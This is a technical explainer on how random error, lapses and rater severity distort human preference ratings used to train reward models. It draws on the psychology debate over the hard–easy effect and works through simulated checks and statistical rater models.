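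People who got both ordinary comparisons right were correct on 92.2% of the remaining questions, while those who missed at least one were correct on 81.1%. With the explicit instructions, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The disguised questions separated careful raters from careless ones better, by 11 points instead of 7, but with only 45 people in each group and seven other questions per person, that advantage could easily be chance.

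Two questions are also too few to judge an individual. A rater with a lapse rate of 20% would get both right 81% of the time, but would get 20 out of 20 right only 12% of the time. Liu and colleagues suggest using between a few tens and a hundred questions. They propose selecting the comparisons on which an existing reward model is most certain, then having experts check them, because the model may still be wrong on some and raters who answered those correctly would lose their bonus.

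Known-answer questions are a poor measure of response error on close comparisons, because a small error won't change a very clear choice. Ratings can be more informative. In a study by Li and colleagues, three plainly harmful prompts received an average rating of 92.0, and three plainly harmless ones averaged 6.6. If every rater's actual opinion was exactly 100 for the harmful prompts and 0 for the harmless ones, a response error of about 20 points at the top and 17 at the bottom would produce those averages. Raters may well have held less extreme opinions, in which case the error was smaller.

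### Response times

Response times can add information about clear-cut comparisons, where raters nearly always make the same choice. People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until they have enough to choose one answer. Let $r$ be the reward gap, which in this model is the average rate at which evidence builds up. If the amount of evidence needed is set to 1, then

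$$P(\text{A over B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2r}} \qquad\qquad \text{average time} = \frac{\tanh(r)}{r}$$

People choose the better answer almost equally often at a gap of 2 (98.2%) and a gap of 4 (99.97%), but the average time they take falls by about half, from 0.48 units to 0.25.

Sawarni and colleagues' main proof covers linear reward functions, which score an answer by a weighted sum of its features. It shows that the estimation error grows exponentially with the size of the rewards when only choices are used, but polynomially when response times are added, so response times help most when preferences are strong. Adding response times also improved reward estimates in experiments on synthetic and partly synthetic data.

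Real response times for long AI answers are harder to interpret, because they include reading time and some people are slower than others. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) therefore compares times only within the same rater or a similar group. With simulated response times, its method needed 61% to 83% of the data to match the accuracy of a standard Bradley–Terry model. A fast response may also come from someone who didn't read the answers, so a team should check whether its fastest raters get the known-answer questions right.

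## Testing whether a trend is real

Once a team has measured its raters' noise, it can work out how much of a suspected trend that noise would produce on its own. Psychologists faced the same problem with the hard–easy effect, and the tests they developed also suit preference data.

The effect goes back to a 1977 study in which Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff used general-knowledge questions and found that overconfidence turned into underconfidence once people got more than about 75% of the answers right. Later reviewers called the effect robust. Hardly anyone disputes that the pattern appears in the data, but psychologists have disagreed for decades about its cause.

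### Competing explanations

In 1992, Griffin and Tversky proposed that people focus too much on the strength of evidence (how extreme it is) and too little on its weight (how reliable it is). On this account, people are overconfident when they judge a restaurant from three glowing reviews, which are strong evidence with little weight, and underconfident when they judge it from 500 mildly favorable ones, which are weaker evidence with a lot of weight. This would explain the hard–easy effect if hard questions tend to come with strong but unreliable evidence.

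Ferrell and McGoey had offered a different account in 1980, in which a person senses how strongly the evidence favors one answer and compares that feeling with a set of thresholds, one for each level of confidence. People don't move the thresholds enough when the questions get harder or easier. For example, if the evidence favors the right answer by 1 unit on average, with a standard deviation of 1, someone who feels that it favors an answer by 1.1 units should be 90% confident. On harder questions, where the average is 0.5 units, the same feeling is right only 75% of the time. On easier ones, where the average is 2 units, it is right 99% of the time. A person who says "90%" in all three cases shows the hard–easy effect.

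Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, attributed overconfidence to how the questions are chosen. They argued that people who don't know an answer rely on a cue, and that their confidence matches how often the cue works in everyday life. To judge which of two German cities is larger, for example, someone might ask which one has a team in the top football league. When only one of two West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants had a team, that city was the larger one in 91% of pairs. A person who trusts this cue and says "91%" will be well calibrated on pairs drawn at random. But people who write quizzes like surprising answers, so they may include too many pairs where the cue fails, which lowers the person's accuracy while their confidence stays at 91%.

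Random error is the remaining candidate. *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) addressed opposite conclusions from two research traditions. In one, researchers asked people to judge events of known probability and found that their reports were not extreme enough. Calibration researchers instead checked how often people were right at each reported probability, and found that the reports were too extreme. The paper showed that accurate private judgments plus random error could produce both results.

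More than one of these explanations could be true. Merkle proved that nearly any judge will show the hard–easy effect, so researchers can't choose between the explanations just by finding the effect again.

### The 2000 review

Juslin and colleagues tested the explanations against the published data. They included only results from people without professional expertise in the subject who answered general-knowledge questions with two possible answers and rated their confidence on a half-range scale. They found 95 independent results from selected questions and 35 from representative ones. A study counted as representative only if it defined a natural population, such as all the countries in the world, and drew its items at random from that population.

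| | Selected questions | Representative questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Share correct | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Overconfidence | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Average size of the bias, ignoring its direction | 0.10 | 0.03 |

People were equally confident on selected and randomly sampled questions, so the difference in overconfidence came from accuracy, as Gigerenzer and colleagues had predicted. But the selected questions were also harder. In *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments* (1996), Brenner, Koehler and colleagues had written that they knew of no evidence that random sampling reduces overconfidence except by making the questions easier.

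To separate the effect of question selection from that of accuracy, Juslin and colleagues took the representative sets with less than 70% correct and matched them with selected sets of the same accuracy. Both groups averaged 65% correct, but overconfidence was 10 points on the selected sets and 5 on the representative ones. The choice of questions therefore seems to matter even when accuracy is equal. Under their error model, the ends of the scale would produce about 3 of the 5 points on the representative sets.

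They also sorted the sets by average confidence instead of accuracy, and neither kind of question showed a reliable trend. Overconfidence stayed close to zero at every level of confidence on representative questions, and was higher but still fairly constant on selected ones. Average confidence contains less measurement error than accuracy does, so sorting by it creates a smaller artefact.

The usual way of sorting gave a clear hard–easy effect even on representative questions. To see how much of it was real, Juslin and colleagues corrected 17 representative sets from their own laboratory for the scale-end effect by subtracting the trend their error model predicted.

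For the linear dependency, they used a method from Klayman, Soll and colleagues (1999), in *Overconfidence*. An analyst splits each set of questions in two, measures difficulty by the share correct in one half, and measures overconfidence in the other. A run of lucky guesses in the first half makes the set look easier, but it no longer makes people look underconfident, because their overconfidence comes from different questions. The analyst then swaps the halves to use all the data. Klayman and colleagues applied this to eight topics and found no significant hard–easy effect. In the data from Juslin and colleagues' laboratory, the slopes were:

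| Correction | Slope, with 95% margin | Variance in overconfidence explained by difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.63 ± 0.31 | 51% |
| Scale ends | −0.41 ± 0.31 | 31% |
| Linear dependency | −0.42 ± 0.27 | 23% |
| Both | −0.20 ± 0.27 | 6% |

After both corrections, the line predicts 3 points of overconfidence when half the answers are correct and 6 points of underconfidence when all of them are. Juslin and colleagues conclude that little of the effect remains and that their estimates, if right, refute Griffin and Tversky's account. They also warn that every correction rests on assumptions that are hard to check, and that errors may build up when analysts combine corrections. But they argue that either correction alone reduces the effect to a level they consider modest.

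The final slope is not significant, but the data are compatible with any slope from −0.47 to +0.07. That range is probably too narrow, because swapping the halves turns 17 sets into 34 data points that are not independent.

Splitting the questions also makes real trends look weaker, because half as many questions give a noisier measure of difficulty. If luck accounts for 15% of the variance in accuracy between full sets, it accounts for about 26% between half sets. A real slope of −0.57 would then appear as −0.63 in the full sets and −0.42 in the split ones, which are the figures in the table. Most of the apparent correction could therefore be a loss of precision, though the margins of error are too wide to confirm this or rule it out.

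Juslin and colleagues proposed a further test that doesn't depend on slopes. Overconfidence should count as clear evidence of a bias in thinking only if it appears at most levels of difficulty, not just on hard questions, where artefacts would produce it anyway. They found no study in which people answered more than 75% of representative questions correctly and were significantly overconfident. Griffin and Tversky had relied on three topics, on which people answered 68%, 51% and 49% of the questions correctly. This is a fair test of the claim that people are generally overconfident, but not of Griffin and Tversky's theory, which itself predicts underconfidence when the evidence is weak but reliable.

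### The case for a real bias

Some researchers who believe overconfidence is a real bias don't defend the hard–easy effect. Brenner and colleagues call the effect "hardly surprising", because accuracy is part of the definition of overconfidence. They argue instead from average confidence minus average accuracy, which is the same whichever variable goes on the horizontal axis. If the same data appear to show overconfidence on one plot and underconfidence on another, they say, the analyst is using the wrong measure. Harvey (1997) makes a related complaint that those who explain overconfidence by random error seem to mean something quite different by "overconfidence" than the psychologists who first tried to explain it.

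Brenner and colleagues also cite a study by Griffin and Tversky, in which people compared the populations of randomly chosen US states with 75% confidence and 68% accuracy. In their own experiment, 39 students read short personality profiles, such as "extrovert, intuitive, decisive", and predicted how other students with those profiles had answered 78 questions about their habits and preferred jobs. Average confidence was 72.1% and accuracy was 59.6%. The gap was practically the same whether people predicted one student's answers or estimated the percentage of a group.

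The ends of the scale can't explain all of that 12.5-point gap. With the response error that Juslin and colleagues estimated, the scale would add only about 6 points even if everyone were purely guessing. But the researchers chose the questions themselves, and predicting a stranger's habits is not general knowledge. Juslin and colleagues limit their conclusion to general knowledge and say that biases may operate elsewhere, so both sides could be right.

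Budescu, Wallsten and Au (1997), two of whom had helped develop the random-error explanation, provide more direct evidence. They designed a method to compare people's judgments with those expected from perfectly calibrated judges who make random errors. In a new study, they found clear overconfidence beyond what random errors would produce.

*Option fixation* (2007) responded to the 2000 review with experiments. Sieck, Merkle and Van Zandt suspected that people settle on the more familiar answer, build an explanation of why it is true, and hardly consider the alternative. To counter this, they had people choose an answer and then estimate the probability that each option was true as if they had never seen the other one. Both confidence and overconfidence fell in two experiments.

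Changing the suspected cause and looking for a difference is a better way to find a cause than studying slopes. But the new procedure also replaces the half-range scale with a full-range one, where random error doesn't inflate an undecided person's confidence, so some of the drop could come from the change of scale.

The size of the random error is in dispute. Merkle describes work with Sieck and Van Zandt in which the error model could mimic data from models with real biases, so the estimated error may include some of that bias. Olsson, Juslin and Winman (2008) replied in *The role of random error in confidence judgment*. Merkle notes that both sides find the estimated error surprisingly large.

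More recently, Guggenmos (2022), in *Reverse engineering of metacognition*, accepted that random error can explain the classic hard–easy effect and argued that measuring a real bias requires a model of how people turn evidence into reported confidence. The debate gives good reason to distrust the slope, but much less reason to think that people's confidence is right on average in every task.

### Five checks on an invented dataset

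A team that finds a trend in its own ratings can borrow five checks from this debate:

1. Plot every rating, not just the averages.
2. Define difficulty with one set of scores and measure bias with another.
3. Sort by the ratings instead of by difficulty.
4. Simulate unbiased raters with the measured noise and compare the slopes.
5. See whether the bias keeps the same sign across most of the range.

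Suppose a team has 500 answers, 100 at each of five levels of true quality: 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Three groups of ten raters score every answer on a slider from 0 to 100. Each rater's response error, measured from repeated ratings, has a standard deviation of 20 points. Two experts also score every answer with a checklist of bonus and penalty points, so their scores can go below 0 or above 100. Each expert is right on average, with a random error of 20 points. The team uses the experts' average score as its reference and defines bias as the raters' average minus the reference.

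The groups differ in ways the team doesn't know about. The accurate raters have no bias. The generous raters privately put every answer 10 points too high. The cautious raters privately pull every answer 30% of the way towards 50, so an answer worth 90 seems to them like a 78. On average, the team would find:

| | Accurate raters | Generous raters | Cautious raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average bias | 0 | +8.4 | 0 |
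| Slope of bias on the reference score | −0.27 | −0.28 | −0.46 |
| Slope with one expert defining difficulty and the other measuring bias | −0.06 | −0.07 | −0.22 |
| The same slope, corrected for noise in the first expert's scores | −0.08 | −0.11 | −0.33 |
| Slope of bias on the average rating | −0.04 | −0.06 | −0.36 |

All three groups seem too harsh on good answers and too kind to bad ones. Even the accurate raters have a slope of −0.27, so they appear to score answers about 11 points too low when the reference is 90 and about 11 points too high when it is 10.

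**Plotting every rating** shows where the scale cuts off errors. For answers worth 90, 31% of the accurate raters' scores are exactly 100, compared with 50% of the generous raters' and 14% of the cautious raters'. Almost no scores are exactly 100 for answers in the middle of the scale. The averages near the top are therefore unreliable. But the team can't tell from a plot whether a particular 100 is an honest opinion or a 90 with an upward error.

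**Splitting the reference** removes most of the accurate raters' trend. If one expert scores an answer too high, that answer looks easier, but the bias is now measured against the other expert's score. As in the 2000 review, the split also weakens real trends, and the cautious raters' slope shrinks to −0.22. Dividing by the correlation between the two experts (0.67) restores it to −0.33. The accurate raters' remaining slope of −0.08 is the scale-end effect, which splitting can't remove. Splitting also can't remove errors that the experts share. If their checklist omits a flaw, both will overrate the answers that have it, and the linear dependency will return.

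Reversing the sort gives nearly flat slopes for the accurate and generous raters and a steep one for the cautious raters. A trend that appears in both directions is harder to attribute to noise in the reference. The raters' errors now enter both variables and push the slope upwards, so this check works here only because each average combines ten ratings. With one rating per answer, the accurate and cautious raters would both have a slope of +0.25, and the team couldn't tell the two groups apart.

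**Simulating unbiased raters** takes more work but deals with all the artefacts at once. The team can estimate the experts' error from the differences between their scores, which have a standard deviation of about 28 points, implying an error of about 20 points for each expert. That error spreads out the reference scores, so the team shrinks them towards their average by a factor of 0.89 to match the likely spread of true quality. It then treats the results as the true scores, adds new random errors for the experts and raters, cuts the ratings off at 0 and 100, and calculates the slope, repeating these steps a thousand times.

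The simulated slopes average between −0.27 and −0.29, depending on the assumptions about true quality, and chance moves each one by up to about 0.04 either way. The accurate and generous raters' slopes fit that range. The cautious raters' slope of −0.46 is far outside it, so their trend is real. The team should also compare the average bias. In the simulations it is rarely more than 1.3 points from zero, so the generous raters' +8.4 is a real bias, though their slope doesn't show it.

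The team has to estimate the simulation's noise from repeated ratings. If it chose the error that best fitted the average ratings, it could mistake the cautious raters' bias for noise. Unbiased raters with an error of 46 points would produce almost the same averages. For answers worth 10, for instance, their ratings would average 13.3 points too high, compared with 13.4 for the cautious raters. The team can learn that the real error is 20 points only from the repeated ratings. A simulation also can't identify the cause of a trend. The cautious raters might truly see less difference between answers, or they might be following an instruction to avoid extreme scores.

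If the error in raters' scores has the same sign at every level of quality, that is good evidence of general leniency or harshness, but a change of sign is not evidence that a trend is spurious. The generous raters score answers too high at every level, by 11.7 points for the worst and 2.0 for the best. The cautious raters' bias is also real, but it is towards the middle, so the sign changes: they score the worst answers 13.4 points too high and the best 13.4 too low.

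The team should check the sign on the split data. On the original plot, the generous raters' line crosses zero at a reference score of about 80, which makes them look too harsh on the best answers.

### When there is no reference score

Few teams have expert scores for every answer, but most of the checks also work with comparisons. Suppose a team suspects that length influences raters more on close pairs than on clear-cut ones. With five votes per pair, it could use two to sort the pairs by agreement and the other three to measure the preference for longer answers. Two votes can only agree or split, so the sorting will be crude and will make any real difference look smaller.

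The team could simulate votes from a Bradley–Terry model in which length adds the same amount to every reward gap. Even this constant effect looks smaller in votes on pairs where one response is clearly better, so the team should compare its trend with the simulated one, not with zero. A difference between the two trends could mean that the effect of length really varies, or that the logistic curve doesn't describe these raters well.

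None of these checks corrects for an unrepresentative choice of prompts. Raters may assume that a detailed answer is more likely to be accurate, which may work well on ordinary prompts. If a team collects prompts on which detailed answers tend to be wrong, the same raters will make many mistakes. Those mistakes are real, but they don't show how the raters would perform on the prompts users send. To measure that, the team needs to include a random sample of users' prompts and run the checks on it separately.

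## Models of rater error

A simulation can show that noise explains a trend, but correcting the distorted ratings requires a rater model, which gives the probability of each possible response to an answer of a given latent quality. A team fits the model by looking for the latent qualities and rater characteristics that make the actual responses most probable. Some models describe all raters with a single number, while others use several for each rater.

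### Response error with a cut-off

The simplest model is the one behind the worked examples so far. On a scale from $L$ to $U$, a rater who privately puts an answer at $m$ reports

$$x = \min(U, \max(L, m + \varepsilon))$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the bell-shaped response error with standard deviation $s$. Economists call this a Tobit model. When fitting it, the team treats a rating inside the scale as an ordinary measurement, but treats a 5 out of 5 as "5 or higher", since any sum above 5 would have produced the same report.

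The size of the correction depends on $s$, so a team that guesses $s$ is guessing much of the correction. If an answer's ratings average 4.49, the best estimate of its latent quality is 4.80 when $s$ is 1 but only 4.54 when $s$ is 0.5.

For confidence judgments, Juslin and colleagues used a fuller version, the combined error model, which also describes where latent confidence comes from. It has four parameters:

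- **Inference proportion:** the share of answers that people infer from cues, such as whether a city has a football team, instead of remembering or deducing them.
- **Predictability:** how reliable those cues are, which determines how hard the questions are.
- **Sample size:** how many cases a person has learned each cue from. Someone who has seen only a few will misjudge its reliability.
- **Response error variance:** $s^2$, the size of the random error in the reported number.

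In the last step, the model adds the error to the latent probability and cuts the result off at 50% and 100%.

Juslin and colleagues wanted to estimate only the response error, so they fitted a version of the model with one free parameter. They ignored the inference proportion and assumed that people know exactly how reliable each cue is. Earlier fits had suggested a sample size of about 60, which would leave an error of only about 5 percentage points for a cue that works 80% of the time. They set predictability so that the model got 73% of questions right, as people had. They then chose the response error variance that best fit 12 numbers: the share of correct answers and the share of all responses at each of six confidence levels.

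The best-fitting variance was 0.02, a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. Earlier studies estimated 0.02 and 0.017. The model's predictions for the 12 numbers were typically off by 3 points, which is a good fit for a model with one parameter. But the 12 numbers pool many people's responses, so the estimated response error also includes differences in how people use the scale.

The model also assumes that everyone's errors are bell-shaped with the same spread, $s$. In the repeated harm ratings in PluriHarms, most people were fairly consistent, but a few were highly inconsistent. A single $s$ would overstate most people's errors in such data and understate those of the least consistent raters.

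### Lapses, flips and temperature

A choice between two answers has no scale to run out of, but raters still get clear-cut comparisons wrong because they misread the question or stop paying attention. The simplest model of this assumes that a rater picks at random on a share $e$ of comparisons, the lapse rate. If an attentive rater would choose answer A with probability $p$, the observed preference rate is

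$$P_{\text{observed}} = (1 - e)\,p + \frac{e}{2}$$

Liu and colleagues use the same model with $\theta = 1 - e$, which they interpret as the effort a rater chooses to make.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) modeled rater lapses in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, an early study in which people compared short clips of simulated robots and video games. They assumed, without estimating the rate, that people respond at random 10% of the time, because the chance of a mistake doesn't fall to zero however large the difference between two clips.

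With $e = 0.1$, the observed rate can't rise above 95% or fall below 5%. Suppose raters choose A 93% of the time. Solving the equation for $p$ gives (0.93 − 0.05)/0.9, or 97.8%. The reward gap that fits 97.8% is 3.78 logits (the units of Bradley–Terry scores), whereas 93% taken at face value implies only 2.59. The correction is much smaller for close comparisons:

| Observed preference for A | Preference without lapses | Gap if the team ignores lapses | Gap if it allows for them | Shrinkage from ignoring them |
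|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 61.1% | 0.41 | 0.45 | 10% |
| 80% | 83.3% | 1.39 | 1.61 | 14% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 2.20 | 2.83 | 22% |
| 93% | 97.8% | 2.59 | 3.78 | 32% |
| 95% | 100% | 2.94 | no finite gap | – |

Ignoring lapses therefore shrinks estimates of small gaps by about a tenth and large ones by about a third, which an analyst could mistake for an effect of difficulty. Suppose length adds 0.5 logits to every gap in favour of the longer answer. If the analyst ignores a 10% lapse rate, length will appear to add 0.45 logits to a gap of zero but only 0.21 to a gap of 3. Raters would seem to care less about length when one answer is clearly better, even though their preference for length is constant.

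A label-flip model assumes instead that raters form a preference normally but report the opposite with probability $f$:

$$P_{\text{observed}} = (1 - f)\,p + f\,(1 - p) = (1 - 2f)\,p + f$$

This is the lapse equation with $e = 2f$. A flip rate of 5% and a lapse rate of 10% predict the same choices, so a team correcting binary data can use either. The two models differ for graded comparisons, where a flip turns "much better" into "much worse" but a lapse could produce any grade.

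Temperature models assume that raters are less sensitive to every difference:

$$P_{\text{observed}} = \sigma(\theta\,(r_A - r_B))$$

A rater with $\theta = 1$ follows the Bradley–Terry model, and one with $\theta = 0$ guesses. Temperature is the inverse of $\theta$, so a noisier rater has a higher temperature. Ignoring a $\theta$ of 0.8 shrinks every estimated gap by 20%. This compression doesn't create a difficulty trend.

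Pooling votes from raters who differ in sensitivity can create a spurious pattern. Suppose half the votes come from raters with $\theta = 1.5$ and half from raters with $\theta = 0.3$. In the pooled votes, a gap of 1 looks like 0.83 and a gap of 5 looks like 2.30, because the less sensitive raters still choose the worse answer 18% of the time when the gap is 5. The pooled data resemble votes from raters who sometimes lapse, even though none of these raters did.

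Lapses are easiest to distinguish from low sensitivity on very clear comparisons. A rater with a 10% lapse rate and a rater with $\theta = 0.886$ both choose the better answer 71% of the time when the gap is 1. When the gap is 5, the first errs on 5.6% of comparisons and the second on 1.2%. A hundred known-answer questions will usually separate the two raters, but twenty won't do so reliably, because the first rater has about a one in three chance of getting all twenty right.

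The team can also use known-answer questions to estimate $e$ instead of assuming it, but the largest gaps remain uncertain. Suppose a group of raters makes 50 errors on 1,000 very clear questions. The estimated lapse rate is 10%, with a 95% margin of about 2.7 points either way. Over that range, an observed preference of 60% implies a gap between 0.44 and 0.47, while 93% implies a gap between 3.3 and 4.9. The limited number of votes on the pair adds further uncertainty. With 100 votes, 93% has a standard error of 2.6 points, so a result one standard error higher would be above the 95% ceiling.

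### Raters who reverse their answers

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, allow $\theta$ to be negative. They train a reward model on comparisons from several raters while estimating a separate $\theta$ for each. A rater who agrees with the scores the model is learning gets a positive value, and one who seems to guess gets a value near zero. A rater who consistently chooses the worse option gets a negative value, so the model reverses their choices and uses them as evidence.

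The method has to identify which raters are reversed. Changing the sign of every score and every $\theta$ leaves every predicted choice unchanged, so the model fits the data equally well if the majority is reversed. Hosseini and colleagues start with all scores at zero and all raters equally trusted, which lets the larger group set the direction. In 200 simulated runs with three reliable raters and one reversed rater, the method always found the correct direction, but it never did with one reliable rater and three reversed ones. When they started from large random scores instead, it succeeded in only 36% of runs with the reliable majority.

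All these experiments use simulated raters. A person who thinks 1 is the top grade would get a negative $\theta$, and their answers should be reversed. But a person who sincerely dislikes what most others like would also get a negative $\theta$, and reversing their answers would replace their opinion with the majority's. The model also handles occasional reversals poorly. When a simulated rater reversed only some of its answers, its $\theta$ ended up near zero or slightly positive, so the method mostly ignored that rater.

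### Severity and thresholds

Ratings in categories need a model that doesn't treat the categories as evenly spaced. In an ordered logit model, a rater gives a rating above $k$ with probability

$$P(\text{rating} > k) = \sigma(m - \rho - \tau_k)$$

where $\rho$ is the rater's severity and $\tau_k$ is the threshold between categories $k$ and $k + 1$. A five-point scale has four thresholds, which can be any distance apart. If an answer has a latent quality of 2 and the top threshold is 3, an average rater ($\rho = 0$) gives it a 5 about 27% of the time. A rater who is one logit more severe does so 12% of the time, and a rater who is one logit more lenient does so 50% of the time.

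The top category has no upper limit in this model, so an excellent answer can have a latent quality far above the last threshold. But if every rater gives an answer a 5, no finite quality fits best, just as no finite gap in quality between two answers best fits a unanimous vote for one of them. The same equation can also be used as an ordinal loss to train a reward model.

Educational testers have long used a relative of this model, the many-facet Rasch model, to adjust exam marks for harsh and lenient examiners. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, propose using it for ratings of AI output. For output $n$, quality dimension $i$ and rater $j$, the model is

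$$\log\frac{P(\text{rating} = k)}{P(\text{rating} = k - 1)} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \rho_j - \tau_{jk}$$

Here $\theta_n$ is the latent quality of the output, $\delta_i$ is how hard it is to score well on that dimension, $\rho_j$ is the rater's severity, and $\tau_{jk}$ is the rater's own threshold between categories $k - 1$ and $k$. If the odds of a 7 over a 6 are 2 to 1 with an average rater, they are about 0.74 to 1 with a rater who is one logit more severe.

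The spacing of a rater's thresholds shows how much of the scale they use. On a three-point scale with thresholds at −2 and +2, a rater gives an average output the middle category 79% of the time. With thresholds at −0.5 and +0.5, they do so 45% of the time. Widely spaced thresholds therefore indicate a rater who keeps to the middle, a tendency testers call centrality. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reverse this relationship at one point in their description, but their analysis uses the correct direction.

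The model was tested on OpenAI's summarisation data, in which 15 raters gave summaries of news articles scores from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, including several kinds of model, human writers and a baseline that copied the first three sentences. Most raters gave many 7s, but three were noticeably more severe, and one of them also tended to stay in the middle of the scale.

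By raw averages, the best two models had learned from example summaries, and a model trained with human feedback came third. After the adjustment, two models trained with human feedback came first and second, ahead of the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute the change to the severe raters who had scored the new top model and avoided extreme scores.

There are two reasons to doubt that explanation. First, a simpler model without rater parameters had already moved the best human-feedback model from third place to second, so replacing averages with a latent scale accounts for part of the shift. Second, the team fitted the model separately to each source. Each fit has its own zero point, and the paper doesn't explain how the team put them on a common scale. Adding the source as a parameter would have addressed this, but the team couldn't estimate that version from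 these data. They present the results as a proof of concept.

They also suggest flagging raters below the 2.5th or above the 97.5th percentile on severity or centrality. This rule would find the most unusual raters in a large pool, but it would flag some raters even if everyone were excellent.

### Rater parameters in comparisons

Comparing two answers cancels severity, but raters can still differ in sensitivity and in their habits. Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, include both in a hierarchical Bradley–Terry model for MENTAT, a dataset of decisions in mental healthcare. Eight psychiatric experts rated five possible answers to each of 57 deliberately ambiguous questions, using sliders from 0 to 100. For each pair of answers, the team kept only which had the higher rating and discarded ties. The model gives rater $a$ an offset $\gamma_a$ and a slope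 $\alpha_a$:

$$P(i \text{ over } j \mid a) = \sigma(\gamma_a + \alpha_a(\beta_i - \beta_j))$$

The slope plays the same role as $\theta$ in the temperature model, and $\beta_i$ is the score of answer $i$. The scores for each question must add up to zero. Lamparth and colleagues fit the scores, offsets and slopes together by maximum likelihood, with a penalty that pulls each offset towards 0 and each slope towards 1. They also keep the offsets between −3 and 3 and the slopes between 0.5 and 2, so that contradictory ratings can't be fitted by giving a rater an extreme offset or slope. They calculate the final preference probabilities from the scores alone.

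The offset is hard to interpret. When two answers have equal scores, a positive offset makes answer $i$ more likely to win, which makes sense only if $i$ marks something specific, such as the answer shown first. Every expert's offset came out positive, and Lamparth and colleagues take this to mean that experts tended to prefer one option over all the others. But the offsets would also be positive if the data listed the preferred answer first in every pair. The offset would then account for part of each result and shrink the estimated gaps between the answers' scores. For votes that split 3 to 1, with a slope of 1, the best-fitting gap would fall from 1.10 with no offset to 0.58 with the maximum offset of 3. A team that copies this model should randomise the order of each pair or use the order in which raters saw the answers.

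To compare the hierarchical model with a plain Bradley–Terry model, Lamparth and colleagues checked how highly each ranked the answer that the question's author considered best. The hierarchical model always ranked it in the top three, but the plain model ranked it last at least once. They acknowledge that this isn't an ideal measure. It depends on the worst-ranked question, and some of the authors were also raters.

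In *LLM-Rubric*, Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2024) train a small neural network to learn each rater's habits. Twenty-four professional raters scored conversations with AI systems on a 1 to 4 scale, which they used very differently. The network predicts a particular rater's score for a conversation from a language model's answers to nine questions about it, using some weights shared by all raters and some specific to that rater. Its predictions of overall satisfaction were typically within half a point of the rater's score, about half the error of the language model alone.

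The network is useful for predicting ratings, but it doesn't correct them. If a rater gives 4s to everything good, the network learns to do the same, and so reproduces any scale-end effect. It doesn't estimate a single latent quality, so the team still has to decide whose ratings it wants. The average rater scored only about 31 conversations, which is little data for learning personal weights.

### Parameters that trade off

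A model is identifiable if only one set of parameter values fits the data best, given unlimited data. Rater models often aren't, because a change in one parameter can cancel a change in another:

| Parameters that trade off | How they cancel | What separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Severity and quality | A harsh rater and poor answers both give low ratings | Raters who score some of the same answers |
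| Sensitivity and reward gaps | Halving every $\theta$ and doubling every gap changes nothing | A fixed average or maximum for $\theta$ |
| Lapse rate and large gaps | 93% fits a gap of 2.59 with no lapses or 3.78 with 10% | Known-answer questions |
| Response error and differences of opinion | Both make ratings of an answer vary | Repeated items |

The overall level of severity can be set by convention, but groups of raters that never overlap are a serious problem. If one group scores only medical answers and another scores only poems, lower medical scores could mean worse answers or harsher raters, and collecting more ratings the same way won't show which. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend three to five ratings per output, but stress that the groups must also be linked. In their data, many summaries had just one rater, but the raters were linked because they scored other summaries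 of the same articles and some summaries had two or more raters.

Hosseini and colleagues prove a similar result for comparisons in which each rater has their own sensitivity, $\theta$. The scores and sensitivities are fixed, except for a common scale, a common sign and a constant added to every score, when two conditions hold. First, comparisons by raters who aren't purely guessing must link all the items, directly or through other items, though different raters can supply different links. Second, the raters must be linked to one another, and each link requires two raters to have compared the same pair of items, whose scores must differ.

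The shared pairs reveal the raters' relative sensitivity. If two raters judge the same pair many times and their choices imply gaps of 2 and 1, the first is twice as sensitive. The condition is sufficient but not always necessary. If one rater compares A with B and B with C, the two gaps add up to the gap between A and C, so a second rater who compares only A with C can still be measured against the first. Hosseini and colleagues used no shared pairs in their policy experiments. They note that a shared reward model still connects the raters in practice, but that this does not prove identifiability.

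Repeated items can help distinguish lapses from sincere disagreement, which shared items can't. Suppose 95% of votes on a clear-cut comparison go to answer A. Everyone may prefer A but lapse 10% of the time, choosing at random, or 5% of raters may sincerely prefer B. Under the lapse model, nobody prefers B and the votes set no upper limit on the gap between the answers. If the same people judge the pair again later, sincere raters will repeat their choices every time, whereas lapsing raters will repeat theirs only about 90% of the time.

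Noise in reporting can also hide changes in a rater's thresholds, so psychologists studying perception have argued over whether people shift their thresholds when circumstances change. Balakrishnan and MacDonald offered response times as evidence that such noise couldn't explain. Weidemann and Mueller (2008), in *Decision noise may mask criterion shifts*, replied that noise in response times can produce the same effects as noise in confidence ratings. Response times therefore don't automatically solve the problem, although they can help measure strong preferences.

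### When the error term absorbs a bias

A model that allows only random error will treat real biases as random error too, which is the objection that Merkle described. The following invented example shows how closely the two can match. One group has accurate latent confidence and a response error of 14 points. The other makes no random errors but exaggerates, so each person's stated confidence is one and a half times as far from 75% as it should be, up to the ends of the scale. Both groups have true probabilities spread evenly from 50% to 100%:

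| Stated confidence | Share correct with random error | Share correct with exaggeration |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59% | 54% |
| 60% | 66% | 65% |
| 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 84% | 85% |
| 100% | 91% | 96% |

The curves differ clearly only at the ends. An analyst who fitted the one-parameter model to the second group would report a sizeable response error and no bias, although the reverse is true.

Unlike either side in that dispute, preference researchers can measure the error separately. If the two groups answered the same questions again, the exaggerators would give the same numbers, but the other group's answers would differ by about 20 points in the middle of the scale. A team can estimate $s$ from such repeats and hold it fixed when fitting the rest of the model. Any stable bias then stays in the estimates, where the team can examine it.

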